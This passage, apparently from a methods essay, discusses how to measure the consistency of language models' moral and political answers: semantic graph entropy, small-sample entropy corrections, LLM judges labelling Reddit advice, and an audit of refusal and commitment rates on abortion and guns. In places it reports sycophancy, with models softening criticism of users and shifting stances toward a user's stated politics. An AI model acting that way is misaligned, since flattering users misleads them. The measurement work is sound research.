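Another approach avoids clusters and measures how far apart the answers are. Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies in Large Language Models*, applied it to moral questions. They convert each answer to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Each embedding is a node in a graph, and every pair of nodes has a cosine distance, which is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The score, semantic graph entropy or SGE, is

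SGE = 1 − D × H, with H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

D is the average distance between pairs of answers. For each answer i, pᵢ is the sum of its distances to the other answers, divided by the total of these sums for all answers. Despite the name, a higher score means more consistent answers, because the formula subtracts the result from 1.

H has the same form as the entropies discussed so far, but here pᵢ is one answer's share of the total distance, rather than the share of answers with a particular verdict. If ten answers form two tight groups of five, every answer has the same total distance to the others, so every pᵢ is 0.1 and H is at its maximum of 3.32 bits. H is also 3.32 bits if all ten answers are equally far from one another. A single outlier among ten otherwise identical answers accounts for half the total distance, and H falls to 2.58 bits. H therefore distinguishes a lone outlier from a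 general spread, but most of the difference between one set of answers and another comes from D, the average distance, which Grewal and colleagues propose on its own as a measure of uncertainty.

The distance between two answers doesn't show whether they disagree about the verdict. Suppose a model answers "It is wrong to cancel on your friend" five times and "It isn't wrong to cancel on your friend" five times. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so the embedding model places them only 0.1 apart. D is then 0.056, and the score, using natural logarithms, is 0.87. Now suppose another model condemns cancelling in all ten answers but gives a different reason each time, and every pair of answers is 0.4 apart. Its score is 0.08. These distances are invented, and Bonagiri and colleagues used an embedding model trained on entailment data, which may help to keep contradictory sentences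 apart. But the formula still allows a model that always gives the same verdict to score far worse than one that is evenly divided.

### Rules of thumb in place of answers

Bonagiri and colleagues also prompted a language model to state the rule of thumb behind each answer, and scored that shorter text in place of the answer. A rule of thumb is a general judgement about right and wrong behaviour, such as "you should keep promises to your friends". Using it removes details of the case and some differences in style, but does not extract a verdict. "You should keep your promises" and "you should make time for family" may come from answers with opposite verdicts, or from two answers that both permit cancelling for different reasons.

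The questions came from the Moral Integrity Corpus, a collection of moral exchanges between people and chatbots. The researchers had a language model, Vicuna-13b, paraphrase 10,000 of the questions, with ten paraphrases per question in the early paper and five in the full one, *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024). Each model answered every paraphrase, so its answers differ because of both the question's wording and random sampling. The score combines these two sources of variation, as the marginal entropy in MoralChoice does, but offers no way to separate them.

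The full paper tested eleven models. The table gives the average scores for seven of them.

| Model | Score on answers | Score on rules of thumb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.595 | 0.575 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.405 | 0.407 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.362 | 0.452 |
| OPT 125M | 0.243 | 0.252 |

Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent, since none scored above 0.681. That is hard to judge without knowing what a consistent model would score. In the early paper, the paraphrased questions themselves scored only 0.860, although they were supposed to mean the same thing, so 1 is not a realistic target. The ranking also depends on which text goes into the formula. The two OpenAI models lead on answers, but both fall behind Llama 2 13B and Falcon on rules of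 thumb. (The OpenAI scores come from a tenth of the data.)

The early paper reports 0.681 for GPT-4 and 0.641 for GPT-3.5, but the full paper swaps these figures, so it is unclear which model was more consistent. The full paper's formula also uses similarities where the early paper's uses distances. Five identical answers should score 1, but the full paper's formula gives them 2.25, or −0.25 if a minus sign was omitted from it. Only the distance version behaves as both papers describe.

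For the full paper, the researchers checked the scores against human judgement by having annotators decide, for 500 items, whether pairs of answers were semantically equivalent. The annotators agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.868. The scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.561 for answers and 0.592 for rules of thumb, so they account for roughly a third of the variation in the ratings. BERTScore, a simpler similarity measure, reached 0.522 and 0.527. In the early paper, which used 1,000 questions, switching from answers to rules of thumb had appeared to help much more, raising the correlation from 0.561 to 0.696.

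The annotators judged whether answers meant the same thing, and two answers can differ in meaning while reaching the same verdict. The check therefore supports SGE as a rough measure of similarity in meaning, but it provides no evidence about how well the score tracks verdicts.

Bonagiri and colleagues also varied the temperature. Consistency fell as the temperature rose when they asked the same question five times, but barely changed when they used five paraphrases. They conclude that moral consistency is a property of the model, independent of how it samples. Rewording the question may instead change the answers so much that extra randomness adds little. Either way, the score with paraphrases doesn't estimate how much a model's answers to one fixed question would vary, which is what semantic entropy and verdict entropy measure.

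### Meanings that ten answers miss

Entropy estimated from ten answers tends to be too low for verdicts, as the first section showed, and the problem is worse for clusters of meaning. A reason that appears in 5% of a model's answers has a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of ten.

To a first approximation, the entropy computed from raw counts is lower than the true entropy by (K − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits, where K is the number of possible categories and n the number of answers. With ten answers, that is 0.07 bits for two categories, 0.22 for four and 0.65 for ten. Verdicts usually have few categories and reasons have many, so when the chain rule splits the entropy between them, a small sample leads to a larger underestimate of the part due to reasons.

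McCabe and colleagues estimate how many meanings are missing with a method that ecologists use for unseen species. If many species in a sample appear only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. The Good-Turing estimate of coverage is

C = 1 − f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of clusters with a single answer. Dividing the number of observed clusters by C gives an estimate of the total. For the 4-3-2-1 split, C is 0.9 and the estimated number of meanings is 4.4, compared with four observed.

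The Chao-Shen estimator uses the coverage to correct the entropy:

H = −Σ C pₖ log(C pₖ) / (1 − (1 − C pₖ)ⁿ)

Multiplying each share by C reserves some probability for meanings that haven't appeared. The denominator is the probability that a cluster of that size would appear at least once in n answers. Dividing by it gives rare clusters extra weight, to account for similar clusters the sample missed. For the 4-3-2-1 split, the estimate rises from 1.85 to 2.10 bits.

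The correction works on average but can be far off for a single question. In the earlier example, a model gives a minority verdict 10% of the time, so the true entropy is 0.47 bits. Averaged over all possible samples of ten, raw counts give 0.38 bits and Chao-Shen gives 0.51. But Chao-Shen still gives zero for a 10-0 sample, because nothing in the sample indicates a missing verdict, and it gives 0.76 for a 9-1 sample.

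The coverage formula fails when every answer is in its own cluster, because C is then zero, and long moral advice is likely to produce this result. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine Good-Turing with a second estimate, which uses the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers. This estimate can be fractional, so two partly similar answers can count as fewer than two meanings. They use the larger of the two estimates, or only the second when every answer is in its own cluster. With ten answers, the combined method came closest to the hundred-answer reference value for all five models on all four sets of questions. On a set of biomedical questions, the mean squared error was 1.64 to 2.04 with raw counts and 0.69 to 0.83 with the combined method.

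These corrections assume that the clusters are right. If the entailment model wrongly separates one answer from nine others with the same meaning, the entropy computed from raw counts is 0.47 bits when it should be zero. Chao-Shen counts the stray answer as evidence of further unseen meanings and raises the estimate to 0.76 bits. McCabe and colleagues note that false splits can raise semantic entropy while small samples lower it, so the direction of the overall error isn't known in advance. Their own method also overestimated entropy on three questions where a very rare meaning appeared among the first ten answers.

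Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use a Bayesian method. They learn a prior for how many different meanings the answers to a question are likely to have from a separate set of questions, then update it with each new answer. This gives them an expected entropy and a measure of its uncertainty, so they can draw more answers for hard questions and stop early on easy ones. They needed 59% as many answers as Farquhar and colleagues to detect errors equally well.

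A Bayesian estimate also differs from the others when all the sampled answers agree. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts and a researcher considers every split between them equally likely before seeing any answers. After ten identical answers, the expected entropy is 0.36 bits, while raw counts and Chao-Shen both give zero. The Bayesian estimate is higher because it allows for the chance that the model would sometimes reach the other verdict, but it depends heavily on the prior. A prior learned from trivia questions would reveal little about moral dilemmas, so a researcher would need to sample many answers to at least some dilemmas before relying on small samples for the rest.

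## Reddit dilemmas: sorting open advice into five blame verdicts

After clustering, someone still has to work out which verdict each cluster supports. The alternative is to fix the list of verdicts in advance and have a judge assign one to each answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did this in part of their March 2026 study. They also had the same models label the same dilemmas directly, so readers can compare the two kinds of verdict.

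### The same posts under four prompts

The dilemmas are 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B. Most of the study tests how changes to a post's text affect the verdicts. Small edits, such as adding a trivial detail, changed 7.5% of verdicts, and retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%.

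For a sample of 1,200 texts (100 unaltered posts and 1,100 edited ones), they varied the prompt as well:

- Verdict-first: the model picks one of five labels, then explains its choice in a paragraph.
- Explanation-first: the paragraph comes before the label.
- System-prompt: the instructions move to the system message, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text.
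- Unstructured: the model receives the dilemma and nothing else, and answers however it likes.

All four models are now old, but newer ones are also sensitive to presentation. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) found that reordering the arguments changed 13% to 22% of the moral judgments of models such as GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

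### Five verdicts and the judge's instructions

The verdicts come from the forum, whose members vote with abbreviations such as YTA ("You're the Asshole"). The replies in the table are invented answers to the Saturday question.

| Verdict | Forum label | Reply that would receive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self at fault | YTA | "You gave your word. Cancelling this late would be unfair to your friend." |
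| Other at fault | NTA | "You've done nothing wrong. Your sister should have told you weeks ago." |
| All at fault | ESH | "Your sister left it far too late, but you'd still be wrong to drop your friend." |
| No one at fault | NAH | "Nobody is to blame here. Two good plans fell on the same day." |
| No verdict | INFO | "Ring your friend today and ask whether Sunday would work." |

Each of the first four verdicts combines two judgments, whether the narrator is at fault and whether anyone else is. A judge can be right about the narrator but wrong about the other people involved.

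The judge's prompt for posts in the forum's own style defines the five verdicts, explains how to distinguish easily confused ones, and gives an example of each. An answer that criticises only the narrator counts as YTA, even if sympathetic. Posts retold in neutral first- or third-person language have their own versions of the prompt, which have no examples but tell the judge to give more weight to what an answer says about actions than to its sympathy for feelings.

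All three versions show the judge the answer without the dilemma. This keeps it from judging the dilemma itself instead of classifying the answer, but it can also hide a verdict. For example, "I'd stick with the original plan" clearly favours helping the friend as an answer to the Saturday question, but without the question it has no moral content, and the judge would probably record no verdict.

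The fifth label also changes its meaning between conditions. In the structured prompts, INFO means that the post leaves out details that would settle the matter. In the judge's prompt for forum-style posts, it means that the answer offers only advice or a summary. A conditional reply ("If your friend can find other help, cancelling is fine. If not, it isn't") fits the structured definition well but the judge's poorly, because it makes moral judgments. The judge's prompts for the first-person and third-person versions are closer to the structured definition, since their "unclear" category includes answers that ask for more information. Models seldom chose INFO when they had to pick a label, so the mismatch matters mainly for open answers, where the judge has to assign a label to conditional replies.

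### How the open answers differed

On the unaltered posts, the judge found no verdict in 21.0% of open answers, compared with 0.2% for the explanation-first prompt and 2.0% for the system-prompt version. The share blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% with the verdict-first prompt to 9.2% with open answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the open answers as mostly supportive and practical, and conclude that the structured prompt brings out a "moral judge" persona that the models don't adopt by default.

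Open verdicts differed from structured ones in 51% to 55% of cases, depending on the structured prompt, with kappas of 0.31 to 0.34. They differed from verdicts given under the verdict-first prompt in 47% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 69% for Qwen.

Some disagreement would occur even without open answers. Repeating the verdict-first prompt changed about 8% of verdicts on average, and any two of the structured prompts disagreed on 22.5% to 28.0% of the unaltered posts. The open condition adds roughly 25 to 30 percentage points to this disagreement between structured prompts. Extended thinking increased agreement only slightly, raising the share of texts for which Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts from 67.8% to 69.2%.

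### How much of the gap could come from the judge

The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, didn't agree well with two human annotators. On the 59 distinct open answers compared in an appendix, it gave the same verdict as one annotator 47.5% of the time (kappa 0.36) and as the other 55.9% of the time (kappa 0.47). The annotators agreed with each other 67.8% of the time (kappa 0.59), close to the 66.1% and 0.57 reported in the main text.

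Human disagreement limits how well any judge can do on this test. Where two annotators give different verdicts, the judge can match only one of them. If they agree on a share a of the answers, the judge's average agreement with them is at most

a + (1 − a)/2 = (1 + a)/2

For a = 0.678, the limit is 84%. The judge averaged 52%, so the annotators' disagreements explain only a small part of its errors.

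A judge can agree with a majority vote more often than people agree with each other, because the vote cancels out some individual mistakes. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o judged whether each of 300 answers suggested that the person asking had done something wrong. It matched the majority of three annotators on 81.5% of the answers, while the annotators agreed with each other on 75.2% on average.

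In the Reddit study, the judge disagreed with a human reader on about 48% of the validation answers, and its verdicts differed from the structured labels on up to 55% of the unaltered posts. If the judge's rate of disagreement with a human reader were also 48% on those posts, a human reader might find that as few as 7% of open answers differed from the labels (55 − 48). That extreme case requires nearly all the judge's mistakes to turn an agreement into a disagreement. It is also unlikely because the validation sample contained extra ambiguous answers, which made it harder than the full set.

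Separating the disagreements by type gives a better estimate. The four models gave about 4,800 open answers to the 1,200 sampled texts. The paper counts 1,642 changes from one blame verdict to another between the verdict-first prompt and these open answers. Those changes and the 21% of answers with no verdict together account for the reported 55%. The split below is approximate because the 21% comes only from the unaltered posts.

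| Open answer compared with the verdict-first label | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Same verdict | 45% |
| No verdict | 21% |
| Different verdict, but the same view of whether the narrator is at fault | 16% |
| Narrator blamed by the label, cleared by the open answer | 16% |
| Narrator cleared by the label, blamed by the open answer | 2% |

The 21% is probably too high. The judge found no verdict in 40% of the validation answers, while the annotators found none in 15% to 19%. If the judge overused the category by the same factor elsewhere, people would have found no verdict in only 8% to 10% of open answers. The judge would then have missed a verdict in another 11% to 13%, though those verdicts wouldn't necessarily match the structured label.

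The 16% with an unchanged view of the narrator is also doubtful, because these cases depend on whether the answer blames someone else, which is often a matter of tone. For example, "You're fine to cancel, though it's a pity your sister gave so little notice" could be NTA or NAH. Ambiguous answers like this could account for all 16 points, although some probably reflect real changes in what the model said.

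Errors by the judge are less likely to explain the last two rows. Its kappa with the annotators rose to between 0.79 and 0.90 when the verdicts were reduced to whether the narrator was at fault. The changes also went mostly in one direction, with 775 toward clearing the narrator and 100 toward blaming them. Random errors would not easily produce this imbalance, though a judge that mistakes gentle criticism for support could account for some of it.

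Extraction could therefore account for up to about half of the 55 points, with 11 to 13 from missed verdicts and 16 from uncertain blame of other people. The fall in blame of the narrator is more certain, because even if every answer with no verdict had blamed the narrator alone, the share would have been 30.2%, still below the 38.2% under the verdict-first prompt.

A second dataset also suggests that a real difference remains. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Each model gave an open answer and, in a separate query, chose between YTA and NTA. When a judge labelled the open answers YTA or NTA, the labels matched the models' own choices 72.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. The 28% disagreement is close to the Reddit study's figure of about 23% on the same two-way question, excluding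 answers with no verdict.

It is also unclear which model judged the answers. The classifier is a Gemini model in a note in the results, but GPT-4.1-mini in the appendix on annotator agreement. If Gemini sorted the 4,800 answers and GPT-4.1-mini sorted only the validation sample, the error rates were measured on the wrong model, and the correction to the 21% may not apply.

The structured answers could easily be used to test whichever judge was used, because each includes a paragraph of explanation and a label that the model chose itself. A researcher could remove the label, give the paragraph to the judge and count how often the judge recovers the label. An explanation written to support a label is probably clearer than ordinary advice, so the judge would probably make more errors on open answers than on this test.

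### Five categories or two

The two-way scheme combines YTA with ESH, which both blame the narrator, and NTA with NAH, which both clear the narrator. Agreement between the annotators rose from 66.1% to 88.7%, and kappa from 0.57 to 0.76. Merging categories almost always raises percentage agreement, because it removes some disagreements and can't create new ones. The increase in kappa, which corrects for chance, is better evidence that the annotators found the narrator's blame easier to identify than everyone else's.

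The judge's two-way kappas of 0.79 to 0.90 are higher than the 0.76 between the two people, but this comparison may be misleading. A two-way scheme has no place for answers without a verdict, so the comparison must either leave them out or assign them to a side. If it leaves them out, a judge that labels 40% of answers "no verdict" is not scored on many of the hardest ones, so its kappa can be high even though it misses many verdicts.

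*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found the same pattern on a scale of how far an answer endorses the user's action. Agreement was 49% and kappa 0.31 with four classes, but with two classes the judge's kappas with the two annotators were 0.70 and 0.86. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same measure and defines it as the share of explicit endorsements among answers that either explicitly endorse the action or criticise it. This excludes answers that only implicitly endorse the action, which probably explains part of the improvement with two classes.

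Merging categories can remove entropy that comes from the judge's labeling rather than the model's answers. Suppose a model answers the Saturday question ten times and always says that you're fine to cancel but your sister could have given more notice. If the judge labels five of these answers NTA and five NAH, the five-way entropy is 1 bit. With two categories, both labels fall into the same one, so the entropy is correctly zero.

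Now suppose the model blames only you in five answers, and both you and your sister in the other five. The two-way entropy is zero again, but the merger has hidden a real difference in the model's answers. The calculation doesn't show whether the spread lost in a merger came from the model or the judge.

The right number of categories therefore depends on the question. "Is it wrong to cancel on my friend?" is only about the narrator, so separating NTA from NAH adds judge error without helping to answer it. A study of how models divide blame within families needs all four blame verdicts and a judge that can distinguish them. A researcher can keep the five labels in the data and report both entropies, since the five labels can't be recovered once they are merged into two.

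The rule for assigning labels also matters. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark for models' tendency to side with the user, counts an open answer as YTA if it acknowledges any wrongdoing by the poster. This rule is deliberately cautious, because it makes models look less sycophantic, but it also turns many mixed answers into condemnations. If all ten answers to the Saturday question said that cancelling would let the friend down, then split evenly on whether to do it, the rule would label all ten YTA and the entropy would be zero.

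In the study of pluralistic preference optimization, the judge labels each open answer to a Reddit post as YTA, NTA or neither. These labels keep the distinction annotators find easiest, between YTA and NTA, and also cover answers that give neither verdict, though the researcher still has to decide how to count those answers.

### The free-form entropy is still unknown

The Reddit study's normalised entropies (0.043 to 0.157) come from labels that the models themselves supplied, so they measure only how stable those labels were. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not measure the entropy of repeated open answers.

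A model whose verdicts on a post vary more between runs is also more likely to change its verdict when the post is edited, at least when it has to pick a label. Structured entropy, calculated from fourteen of the fifteen runs, had a correlation of 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek with how often edits changed the verdict from the remaining run. The predicted chance that an edit would change the verdict was 15% to 25% for a dilemma with a normalised entropy near 0.05, and 35% to 55% at an entropy of 0.4.

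It is unknown whether the same holds for open advice, and the uncertainty of that advice can't be worked out from the totals. Overall, 21% of answers give no verdict. This could happen if 21% of posts always got an answer with no verdict and each of the others always got the same blame verdict, in which case every post would have zero entropy. It could also happen if every post got an answer with no verdict 21% of the time. Each post would then have an entropy of at least 0.74 bits, or 0.32 after normalising for five categories, which is twice DeepSeek's average with structured labels.

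The 51% to 55% disagreement has the same limitation. Some of it may come from variation between repeated open answers rather than from the prompt, and comparing single answers cannot separate the two. Sampling ten open answers to each of the 100 unaltered posts would separate them and would take 1,000 queries per model.

### Asking which side an answer favours

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, found open and structured answers much closer together. They used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia, and concluded that large models were relatively consistent between multiple-choice and open-ended versions. Answers to related questions on one topic were generally somewhat less consistent in the open-ended version. The gap was largest for the models from Yi and Stability AI, which were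 27% and 57% more consistent with multiple choice. Llama 2 was more consistent with open-ended questions.

Moore and colleagues' open prompt asked for a paragraph of arguments about a question such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable. Llama 3 was then given the possible answers and picked the one the paragraph was biased towards. In most comparisons the only options were support and opposition, so a paragraph with equally good arguments on both sides still had to be assigned to one of them. In the Reddit study, such a paragraph would often be treated as having no verdict, which automatically counted as disagreeing with a structured label. Moore and colleagues also tried a neutral option and found no significant change in consistency.

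Their consistency measure is also less strict. They use a version of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of the answers instead of checking whether the top answer is the same. If a model supports euthanasia with probability 0.6 in one format and 0.4 in the other, the Reddit study's method would count a full disagreement because the preferred answer has changed. The standard Jensen-Shannon divergence would be only 0.03 bits, out of a maximum of 1.

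The subject matter probably contributes too. Answering a Reddit post can mean criticising the user, unlike answering a question about euthanasia policy. Models that tend to side with the user may therefore soften their open answers to Reddit posts, and they have less room to do so when they must choose a label.

Moore and colleagues checked their judge against Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o and found a median kappa of about 0.7 across the three. This measures agreement between models, not with human annotators, and they acknowledge that models may all miss the same features of a text. The figure also can't be compared directly with the kappas in the Reddit study. Moore and colleagues took one answer per prompt at a temperature of zero, so their results can't be used to estimate verdict entropy.

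*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* gave its judge, GPT-4o, a narrower task. The researchers asked models for advice on 227 dilemmas and named one possible action for each, such as reporting a colleague who isn't doing enough work. GPT-4o read all three and answered yes, no or ambiguous to whether the advice agreed with taking that action. Two of the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen answers and disagreed on two. GPT-4o matched their final labels 88% of the time.

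That is far better than the 66.1% agreement between annotators and the 52% for the judge in the Reddit study, and several differences in design could explain the gap. There were three options instead of five, the judge could see the dilemma, and most of the dilemmas ended by spelling out the choice. The validation answers were a random sample with no extra hard cases, and the annotators had helped to design the task. The comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

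The judge made most of its errors on ambiguous answers, so the 88% is a poor measure of how well it identifies them. If 10 of the 100 answers were ambiguous, the judge could force all of them into yes or no and still reach 90%. The prompt encouraged this to some extent by telling the judge to try to pick a clear yes or no.

The same researchers found that models' scores on a moral questionnaire with fixed answers correlated weakly or negatively with the advice they gave. The gap between structured and open answers looks much larger here than in Moore and colleagues' study, but the questions differed as well as the format. A model can agree that children should learn respect for authority without siding with a particular boss. The models also gave similar advice, which makes any correlation harder to detect. On authority, for example, their average scores ranged only from 0.23 to 0.34, while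 the standard deviation of one model's score between runs was as high as 0.05.

Naming an action makes answers easier to sort, but it measures what the model recommends, which can differ from its moral verdict. For example, "I'd keep the promise, but nobody could blame you for cancelling" advises against cancelling but treats it as permissible. A judge should record "no" for whether this answer favours cancelling, and also "no" for whether it calls cancelling wrong. A researcher who treats the first "no" as a moral verdict would wrongly count the answer as condemning cancelling.

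## Abortion and gun control questions: coding answers that take no clear side

In the Reddit study, the judge found no verdict in about a fifth of the open answers. The share can be much higher on political questions. In Timoneda's September 2026 audit, five of the six AI systems took no position in at least 76% of their answers about whether abortion should be legal. When so few answers take a side, the entropy depends largely on how the researcher counts the rest.

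### How the audit sorted its answers

The six systems were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. In most conversations, a scripted user first revealed a view on abortion, anywhere from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Later the user asked whether people should "just have free access to guns" and again pressed twice. Each system gave 900 abortion answers.

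Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, read each answer without the surrounding conversation and gave it one of three labels. An answer takes a position if the system offers a view of its own, refuses if it doesn't, and asserts a default if it states one side as though it were simply correct. The judges then scored every answer except refusals on a scale from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Timoneda reported the refusal rate separately and excluded answers that the two judges had labelled differently.

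Mixed answers can get either of the first two labels, because the judges' instructions depend on whether the system presents the view as its own. "I think it's a real toss-up" counts as a position, near 5 on the scale, while "I can't take sides, but here is what each side says" counts as a refusal. This distinction helps to show whether a system gives a view of its own, but it can create entropy where the moral content doesn't vary. A model that gave each of those replies five times would have an entropy of 1 bit, although none of its answers favoured a side.

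The judges gave the same label to 95.2% of abortion answers, for a kappa of 0.89. The remaining disagreements still matter because so few answers took a position. Of Claude's 750 answers to users with a scripted identity, the judges agreed that only 65 took a position and disagreed on 32. Counting those 32 as taking a position would increase the number that did by about half.

GPT-5.5 refused in 7% of its abortion answers, DeepSeek in 76%, Mistral in 78%, Grok in 85%, Claude in 92% and Gemma in all of them. These rates don't measure moral uncertainty. Claude refused only 1% of the time when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and Timoneda concludes that models hold back on political questions because of policy, not because they can't take a position. The rate also changes when users press for an answer. With users who stated an identity, DeepSeek took a position on Catalan independence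 in 19% of its first answers, in 95% after one request for a straight answer and in 97% after a second.

### Where a human coder put the excluded answers

Timoneda hand-scored abortion answers from a pilot with an earlier GPT release, using the same scale as in the main study. Timoneda dropped 33 answers, mostly because they had no final code or because two rounds of scoring differed by two points or more, which left 700. The judges labelled 527 of these as refusals and disagreed about another 28, so the exclusion rule kept 555 answers (79%) off the stance scale.

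Timoneda had scored 347 of those 555 answers at 5, 203 at 6 and five at 7. The judges mostly excluded answers at or near the midpoint, as intended, but more than a third of these leaned slightly towards legal abortion according to the human scores.

Part of that lean may come from how the human and the judges used the scale. On the 145 answers that the judges did score, they averaged 6.47 and the human averaged 7.01, because the judges' instructions put "legal with limits" a little lower than Timoneda did. Some of the human's 6s might therefore be 5s by the judges' standard. Others could be answers that favor one side without presenting that as the model's own view, such as the invented answer "I don't hold personal opinions, but the case for legal access in early pregnancy is widely seen as stronger."

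Excluding these answers raises the average human score from about 5.7 for all 700 answers to 7.0 for the 145 retained.

The comparison with the human's codes can't show whether the judges distinguish refusals from moderate positions, which is where the audit most needs support. The human gave every answer a number and had no label for refusals, so a refusal and a moderate position would both score 5. All the answers also came from one system that never argued for restricting abortion. Dropping the answers with inconsistent or doubtful codes probably made agreement higher than it would be on a random sample.

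### One-word answers about guns

The gun question produced the opposite problem, because some answers took a side but looked undecided. Under pressure, some systems replied with a bare "Yes" or "No". The scale for guns runs from 0 (free access) to 10 (near-total restriction), and the judges were instructed to score only the position asserted in the answer itself. GPT-5.5 gave every bare "Yes" a 0 and nearly every bare "No" a 6. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a 5 to nearly all the bare answers of both kinds.

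The judges' scores correlated at only 0.40 on gun control, compared with 0.92 on abortion. Averaging the scores made the problem worse because it placed "Yes" at 2.5 and "No" at 5.5, much closer together than the answers were.

When pressed, Grok gave 24 bare "Yes" answers and 130 bare "No" answers. These answers have an entropy of 0.62 bits when read with the question, but zero if a judge reads them without it and puts them all at the midpoint. Showing the judge the question would fix this. Timoneda instead rescored the one-word answers by rule as a check. This raised the estimated effect of the user's abortion views on Grok's gun answers from 0.27 to 0.45 points per step of identity.

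### Five ways to count ten answers

Suppose a model answers a question about stricter gun licensing ten times. Four answers are in favour, two are against, and four say "it depends".

| Treatment of the four undecided answers | Counts | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate category | 4, 2, 4 | 1.52 |
| Dropped | 4, 2 | 0.92 |
| All assigned to the favoured side | 8, 2 | 0.72 |
| All assigned to the other side | 4, 6 | 0.97 |
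| Split evenly | 6, 4 | 0.97 |

Unlike the other rules, a separate category requires no guess about which side the model would have taken if it had to choose. Dropping the four answers gives the same entropy as assuming that they would have split two to one, like the committed answers. Assigning them to the favoured side makes the model look as consistent as possible. This can be reasonable for a hedge such as "I lean towards licensing", if the judge reads the lean from the answer itself, but it is unjustified for an answer that shows no lean.

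An even split counts each undecided answer as half a vote for each side, much like the 0.5 default in MoralChoice. Here it gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. Assigning all four undecided answers to the side against licensing gives the same entropy but moves the majority to that side, so the entropy alone doesn't show which side has the majority.

Depending on how the researcher assigns the four undecided answers, the entropy ranges from 0.72 to 1 bit. Checking only the two extremes would miss the top of that range, because assigning all four to the favoured side gives 0.72 bits and assigning all four to the other side gives 0.97. The maximum of 1 bit comes from assigning one to the favoured side and three to the other, which produces a 5-5 split.

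The choice of rule can also change a comparison between conditions. In the audit, among answers that took a position, DeepSeek's stance on abortion moved 1.53 points towards the user for each step on the five-step identity scale. Scoring refusals at 5 lowers this to 0.36. On climate change, the same rule raises Gemma's figure from 0.20 to 0.69, because Gemma refused mainly when the user was a sceptic. Its other answers to sceptics stayed close to the scientific consensus, at the top of the scale, so scoring the refusals at 5 creates a shift that is absent from those answers.

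### Reporting the commitment rate

A better approach is to report two numbers, the commitment rate and the entropy of the committed answers. The commitment rate, c, is the share of all answers that settle on a side. The chain rule then gives the total entropy:

H(all) = H(committed or not) + c × H(committed answers) + (1 − c) × H(uncommitted answers)

In the licensing example, c is 0.6. The split between committed and uncommitted answers has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the six committed answers have an entropy of 0.92 bits. The last term is zero because all the uncommitted answers are in one category. The total is 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.92 = 1.52 bits.

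The pair of numbers is more informative than the total, which can be calculated from the pair but does not determine it. A model with four answers in favour, four against and two undecided also has an entropy of 1.52 bits. Its commitment rate is 0.8, higher than the first model's, but its committed answers are evenly split. The favoured side still has to be stated, since a 4-2 split and a 2-4 split have the same entropy.

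If the uncommitted answers include refusals, the last term is no longer zero. The researcher should then report refusals separately and state whether the denominator of the commitment rate includes them. Of the first section's ten answers to the Saturday question, seven were committed and one was a refusal, so the commitment rate is 0.70 with the refusal in the denominator and 0.78 without it.

A low commitment rate makes the second number hard to estimate. If a model commits in 8% of its answers, as Claude did on abortion across all users and turns, about 81% of ten-answer samples will contain one committed answer or none. In those samples, the entropy of the committed answers is zero or undefined, whatever the model's real preferences. Getting ten committed answers would take 125 answers on average.

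Committed answers from two conditions may also not be comparable. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 5% of its answers to strongly liberal ones. The extra answers to conservatives could differ from those it would have given to either user. Timoneda handles this with Lee bounds, which assume that switching the user's identity in one direction only adds answers and never removes any. Timoneda then trims the excess share, here 86% of the committed answers to conservatives, once from the top of the stance scale and once from the bottom. This puts the true difference in stance between the two users between −0.43 and 4.57 points, so even its direction is unknown. For GPT-5.5, which usually answered both groups, the range is only 3.53 to 3.66.

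The same reasoning applies to entropy. Suppose all ten of a model's answers to one wording of a question take a clear side, splitting 6-4, but only five of its ten answers to another wording do. The five answers from the first set that are comparable with the second could have split anywhere from 5-0 to 3-2, with an entropy of 0 to 0.97 bits.

### Conditional answers can be firm

Answers that say "it depends" often explain what the verdict depends on. An invented example is the reply "Wrong unless she agreed" to the question "Was it wrong for him to publish his sister's letters?" It gives a definite verdict for each case, as the conditional reply to the Saturday question does, and leaves open only whether she agreed.

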